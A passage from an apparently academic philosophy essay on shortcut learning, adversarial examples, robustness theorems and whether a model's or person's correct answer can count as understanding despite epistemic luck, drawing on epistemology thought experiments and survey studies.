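The researchers then edited images to see what the networks relied on. When they moved the collarbones to the top edge of the picture, the predicted odds of Covid rose. Swapping the markers that label the left and right sides of the body also changed the odds, by more than swapping random patches of the same size. Some of these shortcuts worked in Spain too, because the two groups of patients were positioned differently there as well. Good results at a new hospital therefore do not prove that a network relies on the lungs. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* later found misleading differences in sharpness and contrast in one public collection of Covid X-rays, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated.

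Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, uses this classifier to argue that accuracy is not enough for trust. On his view, people should trust a model only if they are in a position to know that its outputs are correct, and knowledge requires safety. If a classifier relies on shoulder position, a healthy patient with shoulders in the same position could easily have received the same diagnosis, so even a correct diagnosis is unsafe. Similarly, a model that recognises gulls by the water behind them would probably call a warbler photographed against the same water a gull.

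### Distance between inputs and distance between possibilities

A programmer can measure how far apart two images are by averaging the differences between their corresponding pixels. Vandenburgh gives two reasons not to treat a possibility as nearby just because its image is close by this measure.

The pixel distance between two images doesn't measure how easily one could have occurred instead of the other. A patient could easily have stood a few centimetres to the side, but that shift may change a large share of the pixels. Someone could also hack the hospital's records and replace a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of a sick patient's. The distance between the two images would then be zero, although a great deal would have had to happen differently for the swap to occur.

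Prompts have the same problem. A paraphrase of the baker problem may share few words with the original, yet someone could easily have typed it instead. A baker who has miscounted her rolls may also type exactly the same prompt as one who has counted correctly.

Vandenburgh proposes that a possibility is nearby if it is likely enough, given the model's output. Suppose a classifier cannot tell Covid from SARS, another lung disease. In a hospital that sees almost no SARS, its Covid diagnoses can be safe. If SARS is common, even a correct Covid diagnosis is unsafe, because the patient could easily have been someone with SARS. With a threshold of 1%, for example, SARS would be a nearby possibility in a hospital where 200 of every 1,000 patients diagnosed with Covid have SARS, but not where two do.

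Vandenburgh treats deliberate attacks the same way. Someone could paint mules to look like zebras, but visitors to an ordinary zoo still know that they are seeing zebras. Likewise, an attack that someone could carry out, but almost certainly will not, is too remote to make a model's output unsafe. He makes an exception for places such as social media, where operators cannot control what goes into the model and attackers have reason to keep improving their methods.

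The threshold has the same problem with lotteries as the weak form of safety. A 1 in 10,000 chance of winning is below any practical threshold, so the belief that a ticket has lost would count as safe.

### Users' knowledge and the model's understanding

Vandenburgh asks whether someone who relies on a model's output can know that it is correct. Different possibilities matter when the question is whether the model itself understands.

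If SARS arrives in a town, the hospital's staff may no longer know that a Covid diagnosis is correct. But the classifier has not changed, and it would be odd to say that it understands X-rays less well because different patients have come in. The hospital can make its diagnoses safer by keeping attackers out of its computers, but this does not improve the model's understanding of lungs. The hacked record would mislead even the best radiologist, so a model's error on it is no sign of poor understanding. Similarly, the baker's miscount makes her belief false without revealing any fault in the model's arithmetic.

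Other errors matter more to the model's understanding than to the user's knowledge. Vandenburgh's condition covers only cases where the model gives the same output. A Covid patient the classifier would have called healthy does not make its positive diagnoses unsafe, just as the wrong answer of 12 did not violate simple safety for 14. But anyone judging whether the classifier can read X-rays would count the patients it misses against it.

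An input can also be useful evidence without being a nearby possibility. No hospital will ever receive an X-ray in which someone has moved the collarbones to the edge of the picture, but when DeGrave and colleagues made that edit, it revealed what the networks were using. If a network relies on the shoulders, it does so on ordinary images too, including those it classifies correctly. We can therefore use a remote case to learn how a model reached its answer, and then ask whether that method could easily have failed in closer cases.

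### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, to make a model fail. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, describes the most famous one. Ian Goodfellow and his colleagues changed the pixels of a panda photograph too slightly for people to notice, and a network labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Other researchers put stickers on a stop sign so that a network took it for a speed limit sign. A pair of patterned glasses made face-recognition software identify a man as the actress Milla Jovovich 87% of the time.

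Such inputs arguably count as close however rarely they occur. Goodfellow's group worried that networks build "a Potemkin village that works well on naturally occurring data", which unusual inputs expose as fake. If that is right, the rarity of these inputs is no reason to exclude them, because a convincing fake would also perform well on common inputs. The changes are also tiny. If closeness depends on how much would have to be different, an input with a few altered pixels is a very close case.

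Hornischer (2025), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, adds a comparison with Gettier's examples. A network that correctly recognises a stop sign has the equivalent of a true belief, and its long training is the equivalent of justification. But if a sticker could have fooled it, its answer is still not trustworthy. The comparison is suggestive but leaves out an important feature of Gettier's case. Smith's evidence was about Jones's car, but his belief was true because of where Brown was. A network shown a stop sign with no sticker may be right because of the sign itself. Its vulnerability to stickers does not make this success an accident, and altered images can fool people too.

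Buckner questions a different assumption, that attacks work because networks have learned meaningless quirks of their training data. He cites 2019 work by Ilyas and colleagues, in which networks trained only on adversarial images classified new, ordinary images well. When the researchers removed from the training images the features that attacks exploit, the resulting networks were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary images. These features therefore carry information about what is in a picture, even though people cannot perceive them. Grote and colleagues call this the predominant interpretation of adversarial vulnerability.

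A pattern can be useful without being a real feature of the objects in a picture. Buckner calls such a pattern an *artifact*. His example is a lens flare, which indicates where the light came from but is partly a product of the lens. But a feature can be real even if people can't see it. Many animals have an extra type of colour receptor, and a bird with one may see vivid contrasts in plumage that looks dull to us. Networks may also detect real features that people can't see.

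Buckner connects this to a puzzle of Nelson Goodman's. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald that people have examined so far is both green and grue, but we expect later ones to be green. The best reason Goodman found for this was that "green" is entrenched in our practices. W. V. Quine replied that evolution had shaped people to notice similarities that were useful to their ancestors. A network has a different history and may group things by other similarities that could also be useful. Buckner argues that researchers need a theory of artifacts before they can decide whether networks are right about adversarial images. He suggests checking whether different methods detect the same feature and whether changing it has predictable effects.

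If the panda network was using a real feature, the attack removed some of its evidence, and the two photographs were close only by human standards. This defence is weaker for arithmetic. If nearly every problem in a model's training data used all the numbers it mentioned, the pattern "use every number" would predict many correct answers. That might explain why the model subtracts the sesame rolls, but the subtraction is still wrong, because the baker needs 14 bags.

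### Strange errors

The size of a mistake can seem as important as the size of the change that caused it. In *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023) call an error *strange* when it results from a change to the input that people either do not notice or consider irrelevant to the task, and would strike them as radically wrong if they knew the truth. Strange errors can occur without an attacker. Researchers have collected ordinary photographs from the internet that cause a standard image classifier to make them.

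Rathkopf and Heinrichs use the concept to argue that counting errors is not enough. They imagine an oncologist who is right in 950 of 1,000 cases and a medical AI that is right in 990. The AI is more reliable, but they deny that this alone makes its verdict better justified when the two disagree. In an example they take from Paul Humphreys, a man called Roger is almost always right about whether a photograph shows a cube, but occasionally he calls a cube a hippopotamus. Such a mistake would make people doubt his other judgments about cubes. We usually have a good idea of what kinds of mistakes to expect from human experts, but not from machines, which may rank possible answers differently than people do. A network's second choice after "cube" might be "hippopotamus", which people would place closer to "elephant".

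Humphreys has suggested accepting a model only if its answer to every input is within some distance δ of an accurate one. Rathkopf and Heinrichs object that no amount of testing can establish this for every input, and that the rule might make people reject an accurate model with a few strange errors in favour of a less accurate one whose errors are familiar.

Vandenburgh replies that human errors can be just as strange. Mistaking a papier-mâché façade for a barn looks bizarre if one considers what the two are made of. He thinks what matters is how likely people are to encounter such errors. This is a good reply for someone deciding whether to rely on a model, but less convincing about understanding. Roger's answer about the hippopotamus casts doubt on how he recognises cubes, even if he never makes that mistake again.

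The sesame mistake has only one of the two properties. The seeds look irrelevant, but 12 is not a radically wrong answer. It comes from subtracting a number mentioned in the problem, so it is easy to see how the mistake might arise. If the model had answered 7,000, we would have more reason to suspect that it had never been working on the baker's problem.

### Why a fixed margin causes trouble

Suppose we choose one measure of closeness and require a trustworthy model to behave the same way on all close inputs. Hornischer proves that this requirement can rule out almost everything we would want from a model.

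Let *s* be an input, such as an image of a handwritten digit, and let φ be a behaviour, such as classifying the image as a 2. Hornischer uses two operators:

- □φ is true at *s* if the model shows φ on every input relevantly similar to *s*.
- ◇φ is true at *s* if the model shows φ on at least one input relevantly similar to *s*.

The model shows φ robustly at *s* if □φ is true there. Hornischer does not define trustworthiness, but he assumes that a trustworthy behaviour is robust wherever it occurs. In symbols, φ → □φ must hold for every input.

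In the simplest version of the result, two images count as similar if they are less than a fixed distance ε apart. The inputs are all realistic images, and they form a *path-connected* space, meaning that any realistic image can change smoothly into any other through images that are also realistic. The proof starts from the assumptions that classifying images as 2s is a trustworthy behaviour and that the model does this for some image *s* but not for another image *s*′.

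1. Because the space is path-connected, a continuous path leads from *s* to *s*′.
2. Divide the path into steps shorter than ε, giving a series of images *s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ, with *s*₀ = *s* and *s*ₙ = *s*′. If the path is 10 units long and ε is 0.1, 101 equal steps are enough.
3. The model classifies *s*₀ as a 2. Trustworthy behaviour is robust, so the model also classifies every image within ε of *s*₀ as a 2, including *s*₁.
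4. The same reasoning applies to *s*₁, so the model classifies *s*₂ as a 2, and so on along the path.
5. The model therefore classifies *s*′ as a 2, which contradicts the assumption that it does not.

A trustworthy behaviour must therefore occur on every input or on none. A model that calls every image a 2 meets this condition, but one that distinguishes 2s from 7s does not.

Hornischer compares this proof to Timothy Williamson's argument about feeling cold. A person feels cold at dawn, warms up gradually, and feels hot by noon. Williamson divides the morning into milliseconds and supposes that whenever she feels cold, she is in a position to know it. At the first moment she feels cold, so she is in a position to know that she does. Her state a millisecond later is almost the same, so if her knowledge has a reliable basis, she must still feel cold then. Repeating this reasoning for each millisecond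 leads to the false conclusion that she feels cold at noon. Williamson infers that a person can feel cold without being in a position to know it. In both arguments, a property passes along a chain of tiny steps until it reaches a case that clearly lacks it. Williamson needs an assumption about knowledge to get from one moment to the next, while Hornischer's requirement of robustness links neighbouring images directly.

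### The general result

Hornischer's main theorem needs neither a path nor a measure of distance. It relies on four principles:

- Factivity: □φ → φ. If the model shows a behaviour robustly, it shows it.
- Robustness: if φ is trustworthy, then φ → □φ.
- Countermodels: if φ is trustworthy and the model fails to show φ on some input, then there is an input on which it robustly fails to show φ.
- Moore-closure: if φ is trustworthy, so is φ ∨ □¬φ, or something logically equivalent to it. The symbol ∨ means "or".

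Countermodels is meant to be a weak requirement. If the model does not call an ambiguous squiggle a 7, there should be at least one other image, such as a clear 2 or a black square, that it would not call a 7 even after a small change. Moore-closure concerns the formula φ ∨ □¬φ, which is true if the model either shows φ already or would not show it on any similar input, so that nobody could trick it into φ with a small change. Hornischer argues that if φ is trustworthy, this resistance to tricks should be trustworthy too. The name refers to Moore sentences, which have the form "*p*, but I do not know it".

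Together, the principles imply that ◇φ and □φ are equivalent for every trustworthy φ. If the model shows the behaviour on one similar input, it does so on all of them, so no boundary separates inputs with the behaviour from similar inputs without it.

To prove this, suppose that at some input ◇φ is true but φ is false. Then φ is true at a similar input, so □¬φ is false, and so is φ ∨ □¬φ. By Moore-closure this formula describes a trustworthy behaviour, so by Countermodels there is an input *t* at which it is robustly false. The formula is then false at every input similar to *t*, so φ is false at all of them, which makes □¬φ true at *t*. But by Factivity φ ∨ □¬φ is false at *t* itself, which makes □¬φ false there. This contradiction shows that ◇φ implies φ. By Robustness, φ implies □φ. Conversely, by Factivity, □φ implies φ and φ implies ◇φ. Hornischer adapts this reasoning from a result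 Frederic Fitch published in 1963, that if every truth can be known, every truth is already known.

The theorem shows that a behaviour cannot be robust everywhere it occurs, but a model may still classify a clearly written 2 robustly if the image is far from any boundary. Safety also differs from robustness in this sense, because it requires the output to be true rather than unchanged. If realistic images shade from 2s into 7s, even a perfect classifier has to change its output somewhere along the way.

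### Three kinds of margin

*Uniform* robustness uses the same margin ε for every input. Hornischer shows that it satisfies all four principles, so a trustworthy behaviour can't vary within a group of inputs connected by a chain of small steps. A model could still recognise 2s robustly if every 2 were at least ε away from every realistic image of anything else, but many classification tasks have no such gap.

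*Non-uniform* robustness requires each input to have some margin, however small. Suppose a classifier reports a stop sign whenever its internal score is above 0.9. An image that scores 0.95 may have a comfortable margin and one that scores 0.9001 a tiny one, but both have a margin because the score changes continuously with the image. This version allows models to make distinctions, but it gives up Countermodels. At a score of exactly 0.9, the classifier does not report a stop sign, though a minute change to the image could make it do so. No image is robustly on this boundary, because some tiny change always moves it off. More seriously, nearly every neural network of the usual kind passes, however badly it was trained, even if its margins are too small for a computer to represent and so useless in practice.

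*Probabilistic* robustness gives more weight to closer inputs and requires the model to show the behaviour φ with a probability above a threshold τ, such as 0.7. It violates Factivity, because a model can show φ on most similar inputs but not on the actual one. A weaker form of Factivity is still plausible, but Hornischer proves that combining it with the other three principles leads to the same collapse, so one of those three must fail as well.

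Countermodels gives an example with two inputs, *a* and *b*, in which the model shows φ only on *a* and the threshold τ is 2/3. From *a*, the weights are 3/4 for *a* and 1/4 for *b*, so φ is robust there. From *b*, each input has a weight of 1/2, so neither φ nor its absence is robust there. The model therefore fails to show φ at *b*, but it doesn't robustly fail to show φ at either input.

Hornischer considers the probabilistic notion the most promising of the three, though he acknowledges that a fixed threshold brings back a version of the lottery problem. He applies the notion to language models by holding the prompt fixed and asking how likely the output is to have some feature, such as mentioning Paris. This measures whether a model would give the same answer if the same prompt were run again, and a brittle correct answer can recur every time.

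### From images to text

Text does not change continuously, and no prompt lies halfway between "bags of six" and "bags of seven", so the version of the theorem about smooth paths does not apply. But Hornischer points out that the same proof works for any similarity relation that links any two inputs through a chain of similar ones. Whether such chains link different questions depends on what makes two questions similar.

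He suggests that for a language model, similar prompts might be synonymous ones. If similarity means having exactly the same meaning, no chain of paraphrases leads to a problem with a different answer. A paraphrase of a paraphrase of the baker problem, for example, still has 36 rolls, 48 more and bags of six. Each problem forms a separate group with its paraphrases, and the theorem requires only that trustworthy behaviour be the same within a group. We would want the model to treat paraphrases alike anyway, so this is not a collapse.

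Near-sameness of meaning is a less reliable test of closeness, because small changes can add up. "Packs them all into bags" might become "packs her rolls into bags", then "packs rolls into bags", and finally "packs some rolls into bags". Each phrase means almost the same as the one before, but the last no longer determines how many bags she fills.

Questions with similar wording can pose different problems. Changing "six" to "seven" changes the correct answer to 84 ÷ 7 = 12, so a model that gives the same answer to both questions gets at least one wrong. We therefore want *modal robustness*, which is continued success across a specified set of nearby possibilities, even if success sometimes requires a different answer.

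The chain argument also applies to success, because the proof of the special case works for any property φ. Let φ be "answers correctly", and suppose one-word edits link all the questions in some area of arithmetic. If every question one edit away from a correctly answered question must also be answered correctly, the model has to be right about all the questions or none of them. Restricting the area to sensible questions may break some of these chains, but changing a number usually leaves a sensible question.

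Any solver that gets some questions right and others wrong, whether a model or a child, must therefore have a correct answer next to an incorrect one somewhere. Suppose seven questions form a chain and a child answers only the first five correctly. Of her correct answers, only the fifth has an incorrect neighbour, so by Heller's standard only the fifth would be lucky. We should thus expect some brittle successes at the limits of anyone's ability. We learn more about the solver from how many there are and which changes cause the failures.

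### Four standards for one problem

Two questions might count as close because they use nearly the same words, mean the same thing, require the same steps, or are both likely to come up in the same setting. These standards give different results for the baker problem.

| Edit to the baker problem | Correct answer | Wording | Meaning | Required steps | Likelihood in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
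| "Six" becomes "seven" | 12 | One word changed | Different | Same operations, one new number | High where bag sizes vary |
| Complete paraphrase | 14 | Mostly different | Same | Same | High |
| Sesame clause | 14 | Ten words added | Different, since it adds a fact | Same, unless ignoring a number is a step | Depends on the setting |
| 36 red and 48 blue marbles go into boxes of six | 14 | Mostly different | Different | Same | Depends on the setting |
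| Nonsense characters that an attacker has found by trial and error | 14 | Depends on the number of characters | Same, if the characters mean nothing | Same | Low unless attackers are active |

Suppose a model answers every version correctly except the one with the sesame clause. If closeness means changing at most two words, or preserving the exact meaning, the sesame problem is not close and the failure does not make the answer 14 lucky. If closeness means requiring the same steps, the sesame problem is close, and one close failure is enough for luck by Heller's standard. If closeness means being likely to come up in use, the same answer could be lucky in a bakery whose customers often mention toppings, and not lucky in a classroom whose textbook never includes irrelevant numbers.

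Similarity of wording is the easiest standard of closeness to measure, but it ranks a different problem as closer to the original than a paraphrase. Sameness of meaning avoids this, but it excludes the sesame clause, the edit that prompted the worry about luck. How likely a question is to come up in use is a suitable standard for someone deciding whether to rely on a model, for the reasons Vandenburgh gives, but under this standard the verdict on a model can change because its customers change.

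The standard of required steps fits the question of understanding best, because understanding why the answer is 14 includes seeing that the seeds make no difference. It is also the hardest to apply, because if deciding what to ignore counts as a step, the sesame problem requires a step that the plain problem does not, and the two are not close. Qu and Gomes's finding about Llama-3.3-70B does not settle whether they are close, because the plain problem contains no irrelevant number to reject at the stage that the clause corrupts.

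Epistemologists can use different standards for different purposes. *Reliabilism and Defeat* (2025), for example, recommends a flexible notion of similarity to explain how new evidence can undermine a belief, but concedes that it counts some unjustified beliefs as justified. Flexibility creates a problem for the argument from luck, though. If we choose the standard of required steps because someone who understands the baker problem would ignore the seeds, we have already assumed that understanding requires success on the sesame version. The model's failure on that version would then count directly against its understanding, whether or not its answer to the plain problem was lucky.

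## Whether understanding can be lucky: thought experiments and surveys

Suppose the sesame problem does count as close, so the model's correct answer to the plain baker problem was lucky. Only if luck of that kind excludes understanding would this show that the model does not understand the plain problem. Philosophers disagree about whether it does, partly because they have different kinds of luck in mind.

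### Harmless and harmful luck

Some kinds of luck are compatible even with knowledge. Khalifa (2013), in *Understanding, Grasping and Luck*, retells Robert Nozick's example of a bystander at a bank robbery who recognises Jesse James when the robber's mask slips off. The bystander would not have seen the face if he had been standing somewhere else, but he knows who robbed the bank. Duncan Pritchard calls this *evidential luck*, because the person is lucky to have the evidence. Boyd (2020), in *Environmental Luck and the Structure of Understanding*, describes a related kind, *circumstantial luck*, in which someone is lucky to be in a position to form the belief. A man who narrowly escapes assassination and then sees a turtle is lucky to be alive, but he knows that he has seen a turtle.

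Pritchard distinguishes two kinds of luck that prevent knowledge. In *intervening luck*, the method goes wrong but an accident makes the result true anyway. Examples are the man who mistakes a dog for a sheep while a real sheep lies out of sight, and the man who reads the right time from a stopped clock.

In *environmental luck*, the method works properly but could easily have failed in its surroundings. The standard example comes from Carl Ginet, and Alvin Goldman published it in 1976. Henry is driving through the countryside when he sees a barn and believes that it is one. His eyesight is fine, but the district is full of façades that look just like barns from the road, and he happens to be looking at the only real barn for miles. Most epistemologists deny that he knows it is a barn, although Ernest Sosa recognises one kind of knowledge that is compatible with such luck.

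Both beliefs could easily have been false, so Pritchard's safety condition does not distinguish the two kinds of luck. Khalifa separates them by what causes the belief. A real barn causes Henry's belief, and a façade would have caused the same belief if he had looked elsewhere. In the sheep case, the lookalike causes the belief. To classify a lucky answer, we therefore need to know what produced it as well as how easily it could have been wrong.

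### The reader of Comanche history

In 2003 Jonathan Kvanvig imagined someone who can correctly answer any question about why the Comanche dominated the southern plains of North America from the late seventeenth to the late nineteenth century. She remembers what she has read and sincerely believes it. But most history books on the subject might have been wrong, and she had no reason to prefer the accurate ones she happened to read. Kvanvig held that she understands the Comanche dominance even though, on the usual theories of knowledge, she does not know the truths in her answers.

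*Folk Attributions of Understanding*, by Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo, sets out the argument behind the example. Knowing a body of information involves knowing the truths in it, and knowing a truth requires that the connection between mind and world be no accident. Understanding has no such requirement on Kvanvig's account, because a set of true beliefs amounts to understanding if the beliefs have the right internal structure, and their origin does not affect that structure. Richard Foley's Swampman is a person whom lightning assembles by chance from particles in a swamp, complete with a vast store of true beliefs. Kvanvig said that Swampman, too, understands a great deal without knowing any of it.

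The Comanche story can involve either kind of harmful luck. If a careful historian wrote the reader's book but the other books on the shelf were inaccurate, the luck is environmental. In Grimm's version, in *Understanding*, someone wrote the book as a joke, did no research and happened to get everything right, so the luck is intervening. Grimm reads Kvanvig as holding that understanding is compatible with both kinds. The Swampman example supports this reading, since nothing about the world caused Swampman's beliefs to be true.

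Grimm asks why a person who can answer a wide range of questions about a subject should count as understanding it but not as knowing it. Goldman and John Hawthorne have pointed to a weak sense of "know" in which believing the correct answer is enough, however one came by it. In this sense the Comanche reader has both knowledge and understanding. This is a problem for Kvanvig's claim that a person can understand a subject without knowing it, but not for the claim that the reader understands, which is the one that matters for the baker problem.

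### The house fire

Pritchard's best-known example is about understanding why something happened. Nero comes home to find his house on fire. He asks a fire officer what caused it, and she correctly tells him that it was a faulty breaker box. He does not know that most of the people nearby in the same uniform are on their way to a costume party. He could easily have asked one of them instead and believed a false explanation. Pritchard maintains that Nero does not know why his house burned down but does understand why, because he has all the true beliefs he needs and got them in the right way.

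In another version of the story, Nero does ask an impostor, who invents a tale about a faulty breaker box that happens to be true. This luck is intervening. Grimm reports that Pritchard thinks it obvious that made-up claims cannot give anyone understanding of how the world works, even if they turn out to be accurate. On Pritchard's view, the real officer can give Nero understanding and the impostor cannot, although Nero ends up believing the same thing in both cases.

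Pritchard treats the cases differently because he regards understanding as an achievement. Carter, Pritchard and Shepherd (2019), in *Knowledge-how, Understanding-why and Epistemic Luck*, define a cognitive achievement as a success due primarily to the person's cognitive ability. (Epistemologists call a success *apt* if it is due to the agent's competence, which is nearly the same idea.) An achievement is therefore compatible with environmental luck but not with intervening luck. A farmer who sees a real sheep in a field where he could easily have seen a sheep-like dog has environmental luck, but his success still comes from his eyesight. If he instead mistakes the dog for a sheep and is right only because a real sheep is hidden in the field, the luck is intervening and his success comes from the hidden sheep.

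Carter and colleagues also distinguish weak achievements from strong ones, which take great skill or overcome a serious obstacle. Someone who works out a mathematical puzzle has a strong achievement, unlike someone who looks up the solution in the back of the book. It is hard to see Nero's success as a strong achievement, because the officer found the cause of the fire and Nero only asked her.

### Does Nero understand at all?

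Khalifa argues that understanding why something happened requires a reliable ability to evaluate explanations, which means comparing the possible ones and rejecting those that do not fit the evidence. Nothing in the story suggests that Nero can do this. Khalifa contrasts two other people, each of whom has an ability that Nero lacks. Tommy can tell real fire officers from fakes but would believe any explanation that a real one gave him. Mira cannot spot the fakes, but she can tell a correct explanation of the fire from an incorrect one, whoever offers it. Mira clearly understands why the house burned down, but it is much less clear that Tommy does.

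He also denies that Nero's luck is the same kind as Henry's. Henry would still have believed there was a barn if he had been looking at a façade, but an impostor would have told Nero something different, and Nero would have believed it. Nero was therefore lucky in his evidence, like the bystander who saw Jesse James, and may even know why his house burned down. Boyd, however, points out in a note that Nero risked believing something false, whereas witnesses who are merely lucky to be present usually risk having no belief at all.

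A better test, according to Khalifa, needs someone who evaluates explanations well and could have been wrong on exactly the same evidence. He imagines a fire officer, Fiona, who examines the remains of the house thoroughly and correctly concludes that the breaker box caused the fire. At the same moment, by coincidence, a grounding wire shorted. The wire did not cause the fire, but if it had, Fiona would have found the same burn patterns and still blamed the breaker box. His argument that she does not understand runs roughly as follows:

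1. If Fiona's understanding is environmentally lucky, she has failed to rule out a rival explanation that could easily have been true.
2. Anyone who fails to rule out such a rival does not evaluate explanations reliably.
3. Understanding requires a reliable ability.
4. So environmentally lucky understanding is impossible.

To support step 2, he points out that scientists design controlled experiments to exclude rival explanations. He adds that a colleague who recognised that either fault could have caused the fire would be a more reliable investigator than Fiona.

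The argument depends on what "reliable" means. Khalifa calls people reliable evaluators only if their conclusions could not easily have been false, so he builds safety into the definition. If reliability is instead the proportion of correct results over a range of cases, Fiona might be right about 99 fires in 100 and still have been lucky about this one. Pritchard can then accept that understanding requires a reliable ability and reject step 2.

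Khalifa's fallback position is that even if Fiona understands to some degree, someone who could rule out the grounding wire would understand better. Lucky understanding would then be possible, but always inferior to the understanding that comes with knowing the explanation. This conclusion is more plausible, but much too weak to support the argument about models.

### The chestnut and the breaker boxes of Rome

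In 2006, Stephen Grimm described a case in which someone is right but could have been wrong on the same evidence. Becky sees a blacksmith strike a chestnut on his anvil, sees it shatter, and concludes that the blow shattered it. The blacksmith normally heats the anvil so that chestnuts explode by themselves, and for fun he times his hammer to graze each one as it explodes. This time he forgot to heat the anvil, so the blow did shatter the chestnut. Becky has identified the true cause, but Grimm thought that she does not genuinely understand why the chestnut shattered.

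Boyd argues that both sides have been asking the wrong question, because understanding depends on how a person represents the connections between things, such as the way a fault leads to a fire, whereas knowledge depends on a belief. In examples like Nero's, the beliefs are lucky. To test whether understanding can be lucky, we need an example in which the represented connections could easily have failed to hold.

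Boyd supplies one. Claudius finds houses on fire all over his neighbourhood and stops at Nero's. A trustworthy electrician tells him that a faulty breaker box caused that fire, and there are no impostors around. Claudius correctly works out that the fault let the wires overheat and ignite the wood around them. But the city has fitted every other house with a new type of breaker box. When one of these fails, it gives off sparks that ignite things stored in the basement. At any other house, Claudius would have heard that the breaker box was to blame, reasoned in the same way and been wrong.

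Boyd concludes that Claudius does not understand why Nero's house burned down, because he does not realise that the case is an exception. Boyd compares this to chess, where a pawn normally captures only a piece diagonally in front of it, but in one special situation can make a capture called en passant. Someone who has heard the name of the rule but cannot say when it applies does not understand why a player was allowed to make the capture.

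An editor suggested to Boyd that Claudius might understand the fire at Nero's house but misunderstand the others. Boyd replies that understanding requires being able to explain every case one takes to be relevantly similar. But this requirement is close to the conclusion it is meant to support, because if understanding one case means being right about its neighbours, environmental luck rules it out. The chess example also differs from the fire, because someone who does not know when the rule applies is missing part of the explanation of this capture, while Claudius has the whole explanation of this fire.

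Kevin Morris, who thinks that some understanding can be lucky, resists such cases differently. He suggests that people rightly deny knowledge in these cases but wrongly deny understanding too, because they do not distinguish the two. Boyd objects that this assumes from the start that understanding is not a form of knowledge.

Belkoniene (2022), in *Reassessing Lucky Understanding*, argues that a recent case, presumably Boyd's, fails to show that understanding is vulnerable to environmental luck, even given that understanding comes in degrees. But Belkoniene holds that intervening luck always leaves a person's understanding less than optimal. This is close to Pritchard's position, though it allows that someone can have some understanding despite intervening luck.

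Yasha Rohwer noticed that in the cases meant to show that understanding cannot be lucky, all of the person's information comes from a bad source. In his own case, which draws on the way scientists collaborate, the bad source supplies only part of what the person understands. This is relevant to models because they learn from many texts of uneven quality.

### Where the disagreement lies

Philosophers often disagree about whether understanding is a kind of knowledge, but their answers do not show what they think about luck. Paulina Sliwa, for example, thinks that understanding is a kind of knowledge. But as Boyd reports, she compares the Comanche reader to a detective who spots a clue he could easily have missed. If she is right, the luck is harmless and the reader both knows and understands.

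Grimm's position is also complicated, because he is more firmly committed to the view that knowledge and understanding go together than to the view that luck excludes both. Wilkenfeld and colleagues note that in 2006 he discussed a class in which each child receives a book naming a different capital of Austria. Grimm agreed with Hawthorne that the child whose book says "Vienna" knows the capital, and thought there are similar cases of understanding. In his later survey of the subject, he compares understanding to practical know-how. If Paul can fix a computer, he knows how to fix it, even if he picked up the skill by luck.

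According to Boyd, Alison Hills accepts environmentally lucky understanding. She also separates understanding from knowledge, using an example that has little to do with luck. You read a good book about Napoleon and work out why he was a great general. A teacher you trust then tells you, out of sheer dislike, that he wasn't, and you ignore this. Hills thinks you still understand why Napoleon was great but no longer know it, because you ignored apparently good evidence. Hannon, in *Recent Work in the Epistemology of Understanding*, does not share her intuition and wonders how much weight such intuitions should have.

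### What people without philosophical training say

Wilkenfeld and colleagues tested several of these cases on people recruited online. In their first experiment, 154 adults each read one of four versions of the chestnut story and rated, on a seven-point scale, whether Becky "knows" or "understands" why the chestnut exploded. In the ordinary version, the blacksmith always shatters the chestnuts with his hammer. In the environmental version, he does so only this once. In a third version, Becky has eaten a hallucinogenic plant, and her hallucination matches reality by chance. In the last version, heat destroys the chestnut and her belief is false.

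People agreed that Becky knew and understood in both the ordinary version and the one with environmental luck, and their ratings did not differ significantly between the two. The hallucination lowered both ratings to around the middle of the scale, and the false belief lowered them further. The ratings for knowledge and understanding did not differ significantly from each other in any of the four versions. The researchers excluded another 132 people for failing comprehension questions, but including them did not change the pattern.

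With only about 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference between the two words. In a second experiment, 46 people therefore answered questions about both knowledge and understanding, and again there was no difference. In a variant that used "knows that" and "understands that", the averages were 6.62 and 6.50 for the lucky environment, and 4.22 and 4.33 for the hallucination.

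Kvanvig's own examples did not separate knowledge from understanding as he predicted either. Eighty people read about either an ordinary man or a Swampman who could explain Mercury's orbit. Those who read about Swampman gave slightly lower ratings for both knowledge and understanding, by similar amounts. Another 82 read about Rebecca, who learned about the Comanche from a library book. In one version, hers was the only accurate book on the shelf, and she took it because someone else had just taken the inaccurate one she was reaching for. This luck had no significant effect on any rating.

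In the last experiment, 98 people read either that a sound researcher had written Rebecca's book or that its author had hallucinated the contents, which happened to be true. Those who read about the hallucinating author gave lower ratings for whether Rebecca understood the history, understood why the Comanche dominated the plains, and knew why they did. Their ratings for whether she "knows the history" were not significantly lower. If anything, understanding was slightly more vulnerable to luck than knowledge, the opposite of what Kvanvig's view implies.

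These results fit Kvanvig and Pritchard's view that a person can understand despite environmental luck, and Grimm's view that luck affects knowledge and understanding in much the same way. Intervening luck weakens people's willingness to say that someone understands, but does not remove it.

### What philosophers say

Epistemologists might notice distinctions that other readers miss. Carter and colleagues recruited people through an online marketplace and philosophy blogs. They excluded those who failed comprehension questions or did not finish, leaving 448 participants, each of whom had read one of eight stories. Half of the stories were about understanding why. In one of these, a scientist called Kate picks an instrument to find out what caused a chemical reaction. In the lucky version, someone has tampered with all the other instruments. In the ordinary version, they all work. The table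 gives average agreement, on a scale from 1 to 7, that the person in such stories understands and that she knows.

| Participants | Statement | Lucky version | Ordinary version |
|---|---|---|---|
| No graduate degree in philosophy | Understands why | 5.58 | 5.60 |
| No graduate degree in philosophy | Knows | 5.67 | 5.88 |
| Graduate degree in philosophy | Understands why | 5.35 | 5.24 |
| Graduate degree in philosophy | Knows | 4.73 | 5.49 |
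| High self-rated expertise in epistemology | Understands why | 4.64 | 5.85 |
| High self-rated expertise in epistemology | Knows | 3.55 | 5.38 |

Participants with a graduate degree seem to judge as Pritchard does, since luck lowered their ratings for knowledge but not for understanding. But the evidence that training has an effect is weak, because luck in these stories did not lower trained participants' knowledge ratings significantly more than untrained participants'. That difference was significant only in the other stories, which were about knowing how to do something.

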